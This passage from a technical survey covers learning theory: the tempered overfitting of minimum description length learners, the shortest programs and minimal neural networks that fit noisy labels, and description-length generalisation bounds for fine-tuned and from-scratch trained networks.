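Tempered overfitting can still produce an error several times that of a very good predictor. At λ = 1, the error can be more than five times L* when L* is 0.01, and almost eight times L* when L* is 0.001. For every fixed λ, this ratio grows without limit as L* goes to zero.

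The table also shows how longer codewords would change the limit. On the source with independent bits, codewords of about 2 log i bits at λ = 1 have the same effect as codewords of log i bits at λ = 2. For L* = 0.10, the longer codewords lower the limit from 0.278 to 0.166.

### From too little penalty to too much

The learner can also let λ depend on the sample size. Zhu and Srebro find the following worst-case limits for L* between 0 and 1/2:

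| Penalty weight | Worst-case limiting error |
|---|---|
| λ tends to 0 | 1 |
| λ fixed | a value above L* that depends on λ |
| λ tends to infinity, but more slowly than m/log m | L* |
| λ stays above 10m | 1/2 |

Stating the first predictor with a perfect fit takes λ·m·log(1/(1 − L′)) bits. For any L′ below 1, this becomes negligible next to the m·H(L*) bits for the errors of h_0 as λ tends to 0. MDL then picks a bad predictor, even if the bad predictors are wrong 90% of the time. These limits are worst cases over all codes, and particular codes, such as one based on program length, can do better.

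The opposite failure can occur with only two predictors. Suppose h_0 has prior weight 0.1 and a worse predictor, h_1, has weight 0.9. The codeword for h_0 is log 9 ≈ 3.2 bits longer, which adds 3.2λ to its total, while its better fit can reduce that total by at most m bits. If λ is above 10m, MDL picks h_1 on every sample, even if h_0 is perfect and h_1 is barely better than chance.

Zhu and Srebro leave open what happens when λ is between m/log m and m. The logarithm comes from their tail bound, which contains log((m + 1)/δ). The one-sided Chernoff bound used earlier for the KL form has only log(1/δ). Their paper does not make this substitution, but using the Chernoff bound in the same argument gives consistency whenever λ tends to infinity and λ/m tends to zero.

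### Choosing the penalty weight

For a finite sample, the best λ balances two kinds of error. When λ is large, the smallest value of λ·KL(p‖q) + H(p) is within about 1/λ of H(q). Apart from sampling fluctuations, the derivation above then gives

H(L(ĥ)) ≤ H(L*) + 1/λ + λ|h*|/m.

Turning entropies back into error rates gives an excess error of at most a constant times

1/λ + λ|h*|/m,

where the constant grows as L* approaches 1/2. The first term limits the cost of overfitting, and the second the cost of penalising h* too heavily. They are equal at

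λ = √(m/|h*|),

where each is √(|h*|/m). This is the target rate for agnostic learning. Zhu and Srebro's full theorem has |h*| + log m in place of |h*| and an additional term of order √((log m)³/m), so MDL attains the rate up to logarithmic factors.

For |h*| = 200 and L* = 0.10, the bound on the population error without the sampling terms is as follows:

| λ | m = 10,000 | m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
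| 1 | 0.287 | 0.278 |
| 4 | 0.157 | 0.129 |
| 7 | 0.167 | 0.116 |
| 20 | 0.295 | 0.106 |
| 70 | no guarantee | 0.106 |

The formula gives λ ≈ 7 for the smaller sample and λ ≈ 71 for the larger. The best values are somewhat lower because the formula ignores constants, but a moderate error in λ makes little difference. At λ = 1, using a hundred times more data improves the bound by only 0.009.

SRM leads to nearly the same balance. In the earlier comparison at 200 bits and 10,000 examples, an extra bit had to remove 3.5 training errors under SRM, while plain MDL allowed 3.2 extra bits for each error removed. The two rules therefore weigh bits against errors equally when λ ≈ 3.5 × 3.2 ≈ 11. Both this value and √(m/|h*|) grow like √m.

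An advantage of SRM is that it can be used without knowing |h*|. Without that knowledge, a learner can instead set λ = √m, which keeps the rate at 1/√m, but the bound is then of order |h*|/√m instead of √(|h*|/m). For 200 bits and a million examples, ignoring constants, that is 0.2 instead of 0.014. SRM adjusts the weight on complexity automatically because its penalty grows like √|h|, so each further bit adds less when the predictor is already long. Grünwald and Langford had already pointed to minimising the Occam bound, which is a form of SRM, as a consistent alternative to plain MDL. They also cite modified two-part codes for classification by Barron and by Yamanishi, both with proven rates.

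A large λ can also increase error when the labels contain no noise. Suppose h* is perfect and takes 200 bits, and the list also has a one-bit predictor that makes a few errors. With a million examples and λ = 71, MDL selects the one-bit predictor as long as listing its errors takes less than about 14,000 bits, which allows about 1,270 errors, or 0.13%. At λ = 1, the Occam bound guarantees an error of at most about 0.014%. So no fixed schedule for λ gives both the 1/m rate without noise and the 1/√m rate with it, but SRM with the sharper penalty described earlier achieves both.

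### When labels are flipped at random

All the data sources above are misspecified. Barron and Cover's analysis of probability models implies that plain MDL is consistent in the well-specified case, where each label is the prediction of h*, flipped with a fixed probability that doesn't depend on the input.

A small change to the source with independent bits shows why. Let bit 0 be a fair coin flip, and let the label equal bit 0 except with probability L*. Each other bit equals bit 0 except with probability a. A bad predictor now fits every training label only if it disagrees with h_0 on exactly those examples whose labels were flipped. When a fraction L* of the labels is flipped, finding such a predictor takes about

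L*·log(1/a) + (1 − L*)·log(1/(1 − a)) = H(L*) + KL(L*‖a)

bits per example. This is never less than H(L*), the cost of listing the errors of h_0, so a lucky fit no longer saves a number of bits that grows in proportion to m.

The margin can be small, however. For a = L* = 0.10 and m = 10,000, the total is about 4,690 bits for h_0 and about 4,715 for the first bad predictor with a perfect fit. At λ = 0.9, the bad predictor's total falls to about 4,240 bits, and MDL chooses it. Its population error is 2L*(1 − L*) = 0.18. For this source, the limiting error therefore jumps from L* to at least 2L*(1 − L*) as soon as λ drops below 1. Zhu and Srebro ask whether there is a discontinuity at λ = 1. This calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that there is.

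There is also no uniform rate of convergence at λ = 1. The error tends to L* for each fixed source and code, but convergence is much slower for some sources than for others. Zhu and Srebro report that the worst error over all well-specified sources with a given |h*| stays above L* however large m is. They bound its limit by 2L*(1 − L*), which is 0.18 for L* = 0.10, compared with 0.278 in the agnostic case. They do not know whether 0.18 can be reached.

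The bound of 2L*(1 − L*) follows from Zhang's weak convergence theorem for plain MDL. The convergence holds for the average of any fixed bounded function, as well as for the probabilities of fixed events, at a rate that depends only on the index of resolvability. The function used here is the probability that a given label differs from a fresh label drawn for the same input. Its average under the true distribution is 2L*(1 − L*). If ĥ fits all the training labels, the fitted model has no noise, and the function's average under that model is exactly L(ĥ). If the fitted model includes some noise, L(ĥ) is lower still.

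The well-specified case is much easier with λ = 2. The proof of the risk bound for two-part codes still works if we describe the noise rate as a number of errors out of m, which takes log(m + 1) bits. On average, the Rényi divergence between the true and the fitted model is then at most (2|h*| + 3 log(m + 1))/m. Wherever ĥ disagrees with h*, the two models give clearly different label probabilities, so a small divergence means ĥ and h* rarely disagree. For L* = 0.10, the excess error is at most about 2.6 times the divergence. With |h*| = 200 and a million examples, the bound on the average excess error is about 0.0012, while √(|h*|/m) is 0.014.

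The same reasoning with Zhang's more general bound gives a uniform rate of 1/m, up to a logarithmic factor, for every fixed penalty weight λ above 1. A constant λ slightly above 1 is therefore enough for random label flips, but λ has to grow with the sample size if the errors may depend on the input.

Plain MDL can be even slower when outcomes are not independent. Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction*, consider any countable list of random processes that includes the true one. They prove that, as with coins, plain MDL's predictions converge with probability 1 and the total expected squared error is at most exponential in the description length of the true process.

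One of their examples comes close to this limit. The true sequence consists only of 1s, and each rival process follows it for a while and then switches to 0s forever, each at a different step. All the descriptions have the same length. At each step, the learner compares the shortest descriptions of the data followed by a 1 and of the data followed by a 0. These are equally short until the last rival has switched, so the learner gives both outcomes probability 1/2. With about a million processes, each described in 20 bits, this lasts about a million steps. The total error is then around 524,000, while the mixture's is at most 14.

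### Continuous priors and Bayesian learners

Averaging over many predictors might seem to protect against a single lucky fit. Zhu, Ohannessian and Srebro (2026), in *Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification*, study a PAC-Bayes learner, which returns a distribution Q over predictors. The learner starts from a prior Π, which may be continuous, and minimises

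m·H(L_S(Q)) + λ·KL(Q‖Π)

over distributions with an average training error of at most 1/2. The worst-case limiting error for any fixed λ is exactly the same function of λ and L* as for MDL. The best penalty weight is again close to √(m/KL(Q*‖Π)), where Q* is the distribution with which the learner competes.

The upper bound follows from the same steps, with the PAC-Bayes bound instead of the Occam bound. For the lower bound, Zhu and colleagues reuse the source with independent bits. Because the entropy function is concave, any distribution that gives some weight to h_0 has a larger objective than one that puts all its weight on one lucky predictor.

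The distribution that minimises the objective is a generalised Bayesian posterior. It divides the prior weight of each predictor by a factor r for every training error, where

r = ((1 − α)/α)^(1/λ)

and α is the average training error L_S(Q). At α = 0.10, each error divides the weight by 9 if λ = 1, but only by about 1.37 if λ = 7.

A Bayesian who believes that labels are flipped at random with probability η, where (1 − η)/η = r, would use the same weights. At λ = 1, η equals the average training error of 10%, which is the value that maximises the likelihood of the labels. At λ = 7, η is 42%, so the learner treats the labels as much noisier than they appear.

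Zhu and colleagues show that a general λ corresponds to estimating η with a prior proportional to

((1 − η)^λ + η^λ)^(−m/λ).

At λ = 1 this prior is flat. At λ = 2 and m = 100, it favours η = 1/2 over η = 0 by a factor of 2^50, and doubling the sample size m squares that factor. Any prior on η that does not depend on m has the same effect in the limit as λ = 1, so a Bayesian who states beliefs about the noise in advance can remain inconsistent in the worst case. To avoid this, the learner has to assume more noise when there are more data, which conflicts with the usual meaning of a prior.

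A full Bayesian would average over η instead of estimating it. Each predictor's posterior weight is then approximately proportional to

π(h)·2^(−m·H(L_S(h))/λ),

written here for a discrete prior. This formula applies the entropy to each predictor separately, not to the average training error. All the lower bounds still hold, so the full posterior overfits at least as badly in the worst case. Zhu and colleagues have not been able to prove the matching upper bound. It is therefore unknown whether the full posterior can do worse than MDL, and whether a λ that grows more slowly than m/log m makes it consistent. For a Bayes learner that takes a weighted vote at λ = 1, Grünwald and Langford's bound still limits the long-run average error to H(L*), or 0.469 when L* = 0.10.

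## The shortest program that fits every training label

As the penalty weight λ tends to 0, MDL becomes the rule that returns the shortest predictor that fits every training label, and its error can approach 1 if the code is badly chosen. Manoj and Srebro study this rule when the predictors are programs in a fixed general-purpose programming language. The programs form a prefix code, and |h| is the length of program h in bits.

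Without noise, the Occam bound limits the error to order |h*|/m. With noise, h* gets some training labels wrong, and the rule has to choose a program that reproduces those labels too. That program gets longer as the sample grows, fast enough that its length divided by m no longer goes to zero. To bound the error, Manoj and Srebro first bound the length of the shortest program that fits, and then show how that length limits the program's error.

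### Building a short program that fits

A perfect fit is impossible if the same input appears with two different labels. To allow noisy labels, Manoj and Srebro take each input to be an infinite string of bits, such as the binary digits of a real number, and assume that no input occurs twice. A program reads only finitely many of these bits. Let b be the number of leading bits it must read to tell the m training inputs apart.

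Suppose h gets a fraction α of the training labels wrong. A simple way to correct it is to store the inputs on which h errs and reverse its prediction there. This takes about b bits per stored input, or α·m·b in total. For 10,000 inputs made of fair coin flips, b is typically about 27, so with α = 0.10 the 1,000 exceptions take 27,000 bits. In a two-part code, a list of the same errors takes only m·H(α) ≈ 4,690 bits, because the receiver already has the inputs in order. A program does not have the inputs, but it only needs to give the right label when it receives a training input, not to reproduce the inputs itself.

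Manoj and Srebro therefore use random corrections. Imagine a table that assigns a correction bit to every string of b bits. Each correction bit is 1 with probability α, independently of the others. The program computes h(x) and reverses it if the correction bit for x is 1. It fits the sample if the table has a 1 for every training input that h gets wrong and a 0 for every other training input. The probability of this is

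α^(αm)·(1 − α)^((1−α)m) = 2^(−m·H(α)).

In a fixed list of somewhat more than 2^(m·H(α)) random tables, at least one will probably fit. The program stores that table's position in the list. This number, called the seed, takes about m·H(α) bits.

The list must not depend on the sample, or the program would have to describe the list too. To show that one list can work for every sample with αm errors, suppose the seed has m·H(α) + log m + log b + 1 bits and all the tables are filled in at random. For any one sample, the probability that no table fits is at most e^(−2mb). There are at most 2^(m(b+1)) ways to choose the inputs and mark the errors, so by the union bound, the probability that the list fails on at least one sample is below 1. Some list therefore works for every sample.

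This argument proves that a suitable list exists without saying what it is. But a program can go through all possible lists in a fixed order and use the first one that works. The search takes doubly exponential time, which doesn't matter here because only length counts. Manoj and Srebro put the search routine at under 1,000 bits in compressed Python. The shortest program that fits therefore has an average length of at most

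|h| + m·H(L(h)) + O(log m + log b) bits

for every program h, where log b is also an average over samples.

The log b term is usually small. Suppose only the bits at positions 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are random, and all others are 0. Telling 10,000 inputs apart takes about 27 random bits. The program then has to read as far as position 67 million, which adds only 26 bits to its length. The limits below hold as long as log b grows more slowly than m.

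No construction can avoid this term. There are fewer than b programs shorter than log b bits, so their outputs on a given input can form fewer than 2^b combinations. Two of the 2^b possible inputs must therefore produce the same combination. If those two inputs have different labels, no program that short fits both. It is an open question whether the error must also depend on b.

### From length to error

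Someone who sees the chosen program ĥ but not the sample knows that ĥ labels every training example correctly. The examples that ĥ labels correctly have a total probability of 1 − L(ĥ), so this knowledge gives log(1/(1 − L(ĥ))) bits of information per training example. If ĥ errs on 25% of new examples, that is 0.415 bits per example, or 4,150 bits for a sample of 10,000. On average, a program cannot carry more information about the sample than it has bits, so a rule whose programs err this often must return programs of at least 4,150 bits on average.

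Since the training examples are independent, the information from each of them adds up. If ℓ is the average length of the chosen program, its average error is at most

1 − 2^(−ℓ/m).

This holds for any rule that fits every label, and it has the same form as the KL version of the Occam bound at zero training error. The exact form matters because ℓ/m does not vanish. Several related information bounds limit the square of the error instead. For L* = 0.10, such a bound limits the error to about 0.40, while the exact form limits it to 0.278. For L* = 0.30, the limit is 0.55, which is worse than guessing, compared with 0.457 from the exact form.

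Inserting the length of the program with random corrections gives Manoj and Srebro's agnostic theorem. The average error of the shortest program that fits is at most

min over h of [1 − 2^(−H(L(h))) + O((|h| + log m + log b)/m)].

In the limit this is at most 1 − 2^(−H(L*)). If |h*| = 200, L* = 0.10 and the search routine takes 1,000 bits, the bound is about 0.34 at m = 10,000 and 0.278 at m = 1,000,000. It holds for every competitor h at once, so the best competitor may change as the sample grows, as with SRM. But SRM's error approaches L*, whereas the bound here stays at about 0.278 or above however large the sample is.

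### Random label noise

If the only noise is random label flips with probability L*, the limit is exactly 2L*(1 − L*), or 0.18 for L* = 0.10. At sample size m, the average error differs from this value by at most a constant times

R + √(L*·R), where R = (|h*| + log m + log b)/m.

The program's error rate on new inputs is 0.18 because the table's corrections there are random. The correction bit is still 1 with probability 0.10, whether or not h* is wrong. The program errs if h* is wrong and the table leaves its prediction unchanged, which has probability 0.10 × 0.90, or if h* is right and the table reverses its prediction, which has probability 0.90 × 0.10.

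The shortest program that fits may be built quite differently, but its length forces it to behave in the same way. Any program that fits the labels must contain the m·H(L*) bits of noise in them. The shortest one has few bits beyond that, so it can carry little information about which inputs were in the sample. On the training inputs it disagrees with h* about 10% of the time. If it disagreed with h* much more or much less often on new inputs, the difference would reveal which inputs it was trained on. Let D be the average probability of disagreement on a new input. Manoj and Srebro prove that

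KL(L*‖D) ≤ (ℓ − m·H(L*))/m.

With a million examples and the same allowances as before, D lies between about 0.088 and 0.113, so the error is between 0.17 and 0.19. A program that disagreed with h* on only 1% of new inputs would need at least 2,080 extra bits at m = 10,000. The program that stores its exceptions uses its extra bits to agree with h* on nearly all new inputs. Its error is almost the same as that of h*, but MDL does not select it because it is longer.

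A predictor can therefore store label noise and still predict well. Nikolaou (2026), in *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, proves that every rule that fits all the labels stores the same number of bits of label noise, and that its performance depends on how much of the noise affects predictions on new inputs. In one experiment, several learners fit 4,096 noisy examples almost perfectly on a task where the lowest possible error was 0.15. One learner looked up training inputs in a table and took a majority vote among similar examples for all other inputs. Its error was within 0.001 of the minimum, while a full-depth decision tree's was 0.131 above it.

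The limit can be lower than 2L*(1 − L*) when only some inputs have noisy labels. Suppose 40% of inputs have labels flipped with probability 0.25 and the rest have no noise. Then L* is still 0.10, but the limit is 0.15. If instead fair coin flips determine the labels on 20% of inputs and the rest have no noise, the limit equals L* at 0.10, so fitting the noise adds no error in the limit.

Nobody knows whether the error can exceed 2L*(1 − L*) in the agnostic setting. Manoj and Srebro show that their length bound and their information bound are each tight, so combining the two cannot give a limit below 0.278 for L* = 0.10. A finer analysis of the rule might lower the limit to 0.18, which is the value of 2L*(1 − L*). Manoj and Srebro suspect that any source with an error above 2L*(1 − L*) would need a best predictor that is easy to compute but label probabilities that are hard to compute.

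### Why program length does better than the worst code

For the source with independent bits, the code describes only predictors that copy a single input bit. If the bad predictors are wrong 90% of the time, the shortest codeword for a predictor that fits all m labels is about 3.3m bits long.

A programming language can also describe the good predictor together with random corrections, which takes about 0.47m bits when L* = 0.10. By the information bound, a rule with an average error of 0.90 must return programs that average at least 3.3m bits, so choosing the shortest program that fits cannot give an average error this high.

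In effect, a programming language lets us combine a two-part description into a single program by including the list of errors in the predictor. The rule that allows no training errors then needs about as many bits for h* and its errors as plain MDL does. This is why that rule's limit, as Zhu and Srebro point out, is the same function of L* as the worst-case limit at λ = 1. According to Manoj and Srebro, the argument should work for any complexity measure under which random corrections take little more than m·H(α) bits.

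### The smallest neural network that fits

The program with random corrections takes far too long to run, so Manoj and Srebro's result does not cover the smallest neural network that fits the labels. In *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets* (2024), Harel, Hoza and colleagues replaced the search with an explicit construction. Their networks have binary inputs and weights of 0 or 1, and each unit outputs 1 when its weighted input passes a threshold. The correct labels come from a small network h* of the same kind, and noise flips some of them.

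A network of 14 layers and about m·H(L*) weights can identify which training inputs have flipped labels, and two more layers combine its output with that of h*. Each weight takes one bit, so the combined network is about as short as the program with random corrections. If the depth is fixed at 16 or more layers and is at least two layers greater than that of h*, the smallest network that fits the training labels has the same limits as the shortest program, both for arbitrary noise and for random flips.

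The same limits hold for a network drawn at random from all networks of a given shape that fit the sample, even if it has many more weights than examples. The probability that a random network fits the sample replaces 2^(−ℓ). A large network can contain the small one that fits, with one parameter switching off each surplus unit. The weights of the surplus units can then take any value, so the probability of a fit depends on the number of units rather than the much larger number of weights. *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (2024) earlier used this kind of argument for labels without noise.

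The theorems require a sample that is large compared with the square of the input length but small enough that inputs rarely repeat. For uniform inputs of 100 bits, ignoring constants, the sample size m must be well above 66,000 and well below 10^15. The required network width is a more serious limitation. For random networks, it is at least m^(3/4) units per layer before logarithmic factors, or about 31,600 for a million examples. Harel and colleagues concede that this width may be impractical.

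The bound also weakens quickly as the weights become more precise. If each weight can take Q values, the bound becomes 1 − Q^(−H(L*)), because the construction needs the same number of weights but each now takes log Q bits to describe. For L* = 0.10, the bound is 0.48 with four values per weight and 0.73 with sixteen.

Chatterjee and Sudijono (2024) study ReLU networks in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* and measure description length after compressing repeated parameters. They show how to convert a simple program into such a network. If a program with s statements, v variables and values up to B produces the labels without noise, the shortest network that fits them has an average error of at most a constant times s³v²·(ln B)/m. Their paper uses n instead of m.

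The main example is learning to recognise primes from m random numbers between 1 and N. The error bound is of order (ln N)/m, though nothing in the learning rule refers to primes. Always answering "not prime" already has an error of only about 1/ln N, so the bound is useful only when m is much larger than (ln N)². The hidden constants are also large. The program for recognising primes has 11 statements and 9 variables, so for N equal to one billion, and leaving out a further unspecified constant, the bound falls below the error of always answering "not prime" only after about 90 million examples.

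For noisy labels, Chatterjee and Sudijono store each exception in the network, a method that Manoj and Srebro avoid because it takes many bits. If an adversary changes a fraction ρ of the labels, the error against the true labels is at most about C·ρ for large m. Chatterjee and Sudijono say that for small ρ this improves on Harel and colleagues' bound, which behaves like ρ ln(1/ρ). But C grows with ln N, since storing each exception requires specifying a number up to N, so their bound is better only when ρ is extremely small.

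Chatterjee and Sudijono offer no way to find the shortest network except brute-force search. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (2025) addresses the same difficulty for programs. Trying programs in order of length takes time exponential in the length, so the paper uses a pretrained language model to propose candidates and selects among them by how well they fit the data.

*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends the results on random networks to more realistic networks, with ReLU activations and continuous weights. If a fraction ε of the labels is corrupted, the error is of order W·ε up to logarithmic factors, where W is the width of the network. At a width of 100, this guarantee is informative only if fewer than about 1% of labels are corrupted. It also holds only for a range of sample sizes m and eventually gets worse as m grows.

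In *Temperature is All You Need for Generalization in Langevin Dynamics*, Harel, Wolanowsky and colleagues (2025) analyse training itself, using gradient descent with added random noise, instead of an ideal rule. A temperature 1/β sets the strength of the noise. For a fixed confidence level and standard initialisation, the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(β/m) at any time during training, however many parameters the network has. This bound goes to zero only if β grows more slowly than m.

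## Description-length bounds for trained neural networks

Learners that find the shortest program or the smallest network that fits a sample are idealised, and nobody can run them at scale. In practice, gradient descent trains networks with far more weights than training examples. The Occam bound still applies to these networks, because it holds for any predictor however the learner found it, but it is useful only if the trained network has a short description.

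### Why parameter counts give empty bounds

One of the experiments below uses a network with 8 billion weights and a sample of 300,567 labelled examples. At 16 bits per weight, the network's description takes 128 billion bits, or about 426,000 bits per example. Even for a network with no training errors, the Occam bound is below 1 only if the description takes less than about 1.44 bits per example.

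The VC bound has the same problem. Zhu, Alur and Kang point out in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) that a network's VC dimension d grows with its number of parameters. Even if d only equalled the number of weights, √(d/m) would be about 163. A sharper proof would not help, because no learner can guarantee a low error on every source when the class shatters 2m inputs. An informative bound therefore has to use something besides the class, such as which network the learner returned.

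For the same sample size, a training error of 0.16 and δ = 0.05, the KL form of the Occam bound shows what a shorter code would buy:

| Description length in bits | Bound on the population error |
|---|---|
| 80 | 0.167 |
| 1,000 | 0.186 |
| 10,000 | 0.249 |
| 100,000 | 0.483 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.96 |

In 2017, Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy computed informative bounds for networks with many more parameters than training examples. Sanae Lotfi and colleagues did so for language models in 2024. Recent methods reach the top rows of the table by describing only part of the network.

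### Describing only what fine-tuning changed

The tightest recent bounds for large models are for fine-tuning, in which a learner adapts an existing network to a new task. The existing weights add nothing to the description length because they were fixed before the learner saw the new sample, so the codeword only has to describe the change to them.

Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tune language models to decide whether a chatbot's response is safe. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), freezes the network and trains a small update to each weight matrix. On the sample of 300,567 examples, these updates still take 0.8 million to 28 million bits, and the reported bounds are 1.000. Lamb and colleagues therefore use a far smaller update, in which each layer has one to four trainable numbers that scale fixed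 changes to its weights. They round these numbers to a few bits and use one scale factor for the whole network. With 32 layers and one two-bit number per layer, the numbers take 64 bits and the scale factor takes 16. A random seed and a record of the chosen settings add a little more.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the resulting bound is 16.9% with 95% confidence, and the measured test error is 16.2%. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gets almost the same bound, 17.4%, so network size has little effect when the original weights don't count toward the description length. Sample size matters much more. With only 792 examples from another dataset, the bound for the larger model is 36.0%, although its test error is 15.8%.

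The short description makes the model less accurate. Ordinary LoRA reaches a test error of 14.1% on the larger dataset, about two points lower than the model with the bound. A held-out test would also give a better guarantee. If the learner set aside 10,000 examples and the LoRA model got 14.1% of them wrong, the Chernoff bound for a single predictor would limit its population error to about 15.0%. Lamb and colleagues argue that a held-out test does not show why a model generalises, whereas their bound relates its error to the complexity of the update. But the bound explains only the last step of learning, not the abilities of the original network, and it is valid only if that network's training did not depend on the sample.

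Zhu, Alur and Kang apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, where a model generates answers and a program checks them. Their update to a model with 4 billion parameters consists of 3,984 numbers with five possible values each, or at most about 9,250 bits. With 456,285 mathematics problems, Hoeffding's inequality then gives a penalty of about 8 percentage points. Sampling the answers adds a second source of randomness, which the proof handles by treating each answer as a fixed function of the problem, the model and some random noise drawn in advance. Across mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy is 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's.

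The bound includes the description length of only the final update, so Zhu, Alur and Kang first train a large LoRA update, which doesn't need a short code, and then train the small update to imitate it. Training the small update directly gives guarantees that are 15% lower on average.

### Describing the training run

To bound the description length of a network trained from scratch, we can encode the information that produced the weights instead of the weights. Prequential coding does this by encoding the training labels. A sender and a receiver share the inputs, the untrained network and the exact training procedure. The sender divides the labels into blocks and encodes each block with the predictions of a model trained on all earlier blocks. A label to which that model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. The receiver decodes the block and repeats the training to get the model for the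 next one. At the end the receiver has both the labels and the trained network, although the sender has not transmitted any weights.

The regret of the prequential code is its length minus the number of bits the final model would need for the same labels. Suppose 1,000 binary labels arrive in blocks of 100, 300 and 600. The untrained model needs 1 bit per label for the first block, the next model needs 0.5 for the second, and the next needs 0.2 for the third, so the code is 370 bits long. If the final model needs 50 bits for all 1,000 labels, the regret is 320 bits. This need not equal the number of bits required to describe the network.

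Prequential codes for language models are too long because they must reproduce the exact training text, much of which is unpredictable. In *Requential Coding* (2026), Qiu, Finzi and colleagues found that for a model with 100 million parameters trained on 2 billion tokens (words, parts of words, characters or pixels), the prequential code is longer than a list of the model's weights at 32 bits each.

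An alternative is to encode a different training run that leads to a similar model. At each step, a student model generates many candidate batches of text from its own predictions, using random numbers that the receiver can reproduce. The sender uses a teacher model, trained on real text, to select one batch so that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on that batch. The message contains only the batch's position among the candidates. This takes about KL(teacher‖student) bits, so the message is short when the two models make similar predictions. The receiver can rebuild the student from these positions without the teacher or any real text.

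Per token, this requential code is one to two orders of magnitude shorter than the prequential code. Under this code, larger models also have shorter descriptions when trained to the same loss, even as the parameter count grows a hundredfold.

Qiu and colleagues insert the code length L into a bound for language models. With D training tokens, a vocabulary of V tokens and loss in natural units, the gap between the expected and the training loss is at most

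C ln V + (Σ + √2)·√C, where C ≈ L·ln 2/D

and Σ is a term that reflects how much the loss varies. They use 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio that makes good use of a fixed computing budget. For text encoded as single characters, with V = 96, storing each weight in 4 bits gives a gap of at least 1.67 bits per character. The requential code reduces this to 0.38 bits (0.26 in natural units) for a model with 247 million parameters, which implies a description of less than half a bit per parameter. For ordinary tokens, the experiments go up to a billion parameters, and the bound keeps improving with size.

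These are the strongest recent bounds for training from scratch, but they apply to the student, not to the teacher or to a normally trained model. The expected loss in the theorem is for a fresh next token after each context in the training text, not for new documents. The code is hypothetical, since finding the right batches would take time exponential in the divergence. Qiu and colleagues calculate its length without constructing it, which is enough for a bound.

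### Regret as a measure of complexity

Yang, Shi and colleagues, whose version of the PAC-MDL theorem appeared earlier, try to make precise the idea that regret describes a network. For fixed training inputs, the labels and any randomness in training determine a probability distribution T over the final weights w. If y is the sequence of training labels, the theorem states that, on average,

regret ≥ H(w) − H(w | y),

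where H(w) is the entropy of the weights under T and H(w | y) is the entropy that remains once the labels are known. For deterministic training the last term is zero, so the regret is at least the average length of an ideal code for the weights.

The theorem assumes that the trained network assigns its training labels a probability of at least T(y | w), the probability that someone who sees only the weights and the inputs would assign to them. The proof replaces the network's probability with T(y | w) and applies Bayes' rule. The result is the information that the labels carry about the weights, plus a nonnegative divergence.

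Yang, Shi and colleagues argue that the condition holds when the network fits its labels well and many label sequences lead to the same weights. It fails if the network fits badly or its weights identify the labels. Nobody can check it directly for a real network. The condition is very demanding when training is deterministic. A large network has many more possible weight settings than label sequences, and changing one label normally changes the gradients, so different label sequences usually lead to different weights. If they always do, T(y | w) is 1, and the network must predict every training label with certainty to meet the condition.

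The experiments test whether regret tracks the generalisation gap, the difference between test and training performance. They cover 540 image classifiers trained on subsets of 15,000 images from CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. The runs differ in depth, batch size, weight decay (a penalty on large weights), random seed and choice of images. Among runs with a training accuracy above 85%, regret has a Pearson correlation of 0.92 with both the gap in loss and the gap in error rate. The best of the six earlier measures in the comparison reaches 0.84 for loss and 0.72 for error rate. The correlation is similarly strong for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, but three networks that fit badly have negative regret, and a description length cannot be negative.

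### The bound for deterministic training

Yang, Shi and colleagues also put the regret into the PAC-MDL theorem, with m training and n test examples. This limits the number of test errors to the largest b for which

Bucket(b) ≥ (δ/2)·2^(−2R/δ)/C(m + n, m).

Here R is the expected regret, and Bucket(b) is the probability that a random split puts at least b of all the errors into the test set. The binomial coefficient comes from specifying the split.

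A short calculation confirms the earlier remark that this bound excludes no number of test errors. Suppose the network makes a training errors and gets all n test labels wrong. The formula for Bucket then has a single non-zero term, which simplifies to

Bucket(n) = C(a + n, n)/C(m + n, n).

The numerator is at least 1, and C(m + n, n) equals C(m + n, m), so Bucket(n) always exceeds the right-hand side of the inequality. The largest permitted b is therefore n, whatever the regret. With 50,000 training and 10,000 test images, specifying the split takes about 39,000 bits, so a shorter description of the weights cannot tighten the bound.

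The paper's second bound, for randomized training, fails for the same reason. It limits the KL divergence between the error rate on the training set and the error rate on the whole pool. For these sample sizes, even a network that gets every test label wrong produces a divergence of at most log(60,000/50,000) ≈ 0.26 bits, while the bound permits divergences up to at least 0.78 bits. The evidence that regret matters therefore comes from the correlation rather than from the theorems about test error.

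### Excess description length

Excess description length, a related measure, helps to explain the correlation. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) define it in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* as the prequential code length minus m times the final model's test loss, where m is the sample size (n in their notation). They mostly use natural logarithms. The measure differs from regret because it subtracts the expected code length of m new labels under the final model, rather than the code length of the training labels.

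Suppose a network memorises 10,000 labels, each a fair coin flip, but still gives each label probability 1/2 on new inputs. The prequential code for the training labels is 10,000 bits long, and the final model can encode them in zero bits, so the regret is 10,000 bits. The excess description length is zero, because nothing the network learned applies to new examples.

Donoway and colleagues prove that excess description length is non-negative on average if no training step is expected to raise the loss on new data. Overfitting can make it negative. They developed the measure to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability the model already has from fine-tuning that teaches a new one, since both can start from the same accuracy. An earlier measure, surplus description length, subtracts the lowest loss that any model in the class could achieve. That loss is usually unknown, whereas anyone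 with a test set can estimate excess description length.

Subtracting one definition from the other gives

regret/m = (test loss − training loss) + (excess description length)/m.

The first term on the right is the generalisation gap in loss, so regret per example contains the quantity it is supposed to predict. This makes a strong correlation between them less surprising. Each block of labels is new to the model that encodes it, so the prequential code length is a sum of losses on unseen data. This also makes the correlation less surprising.

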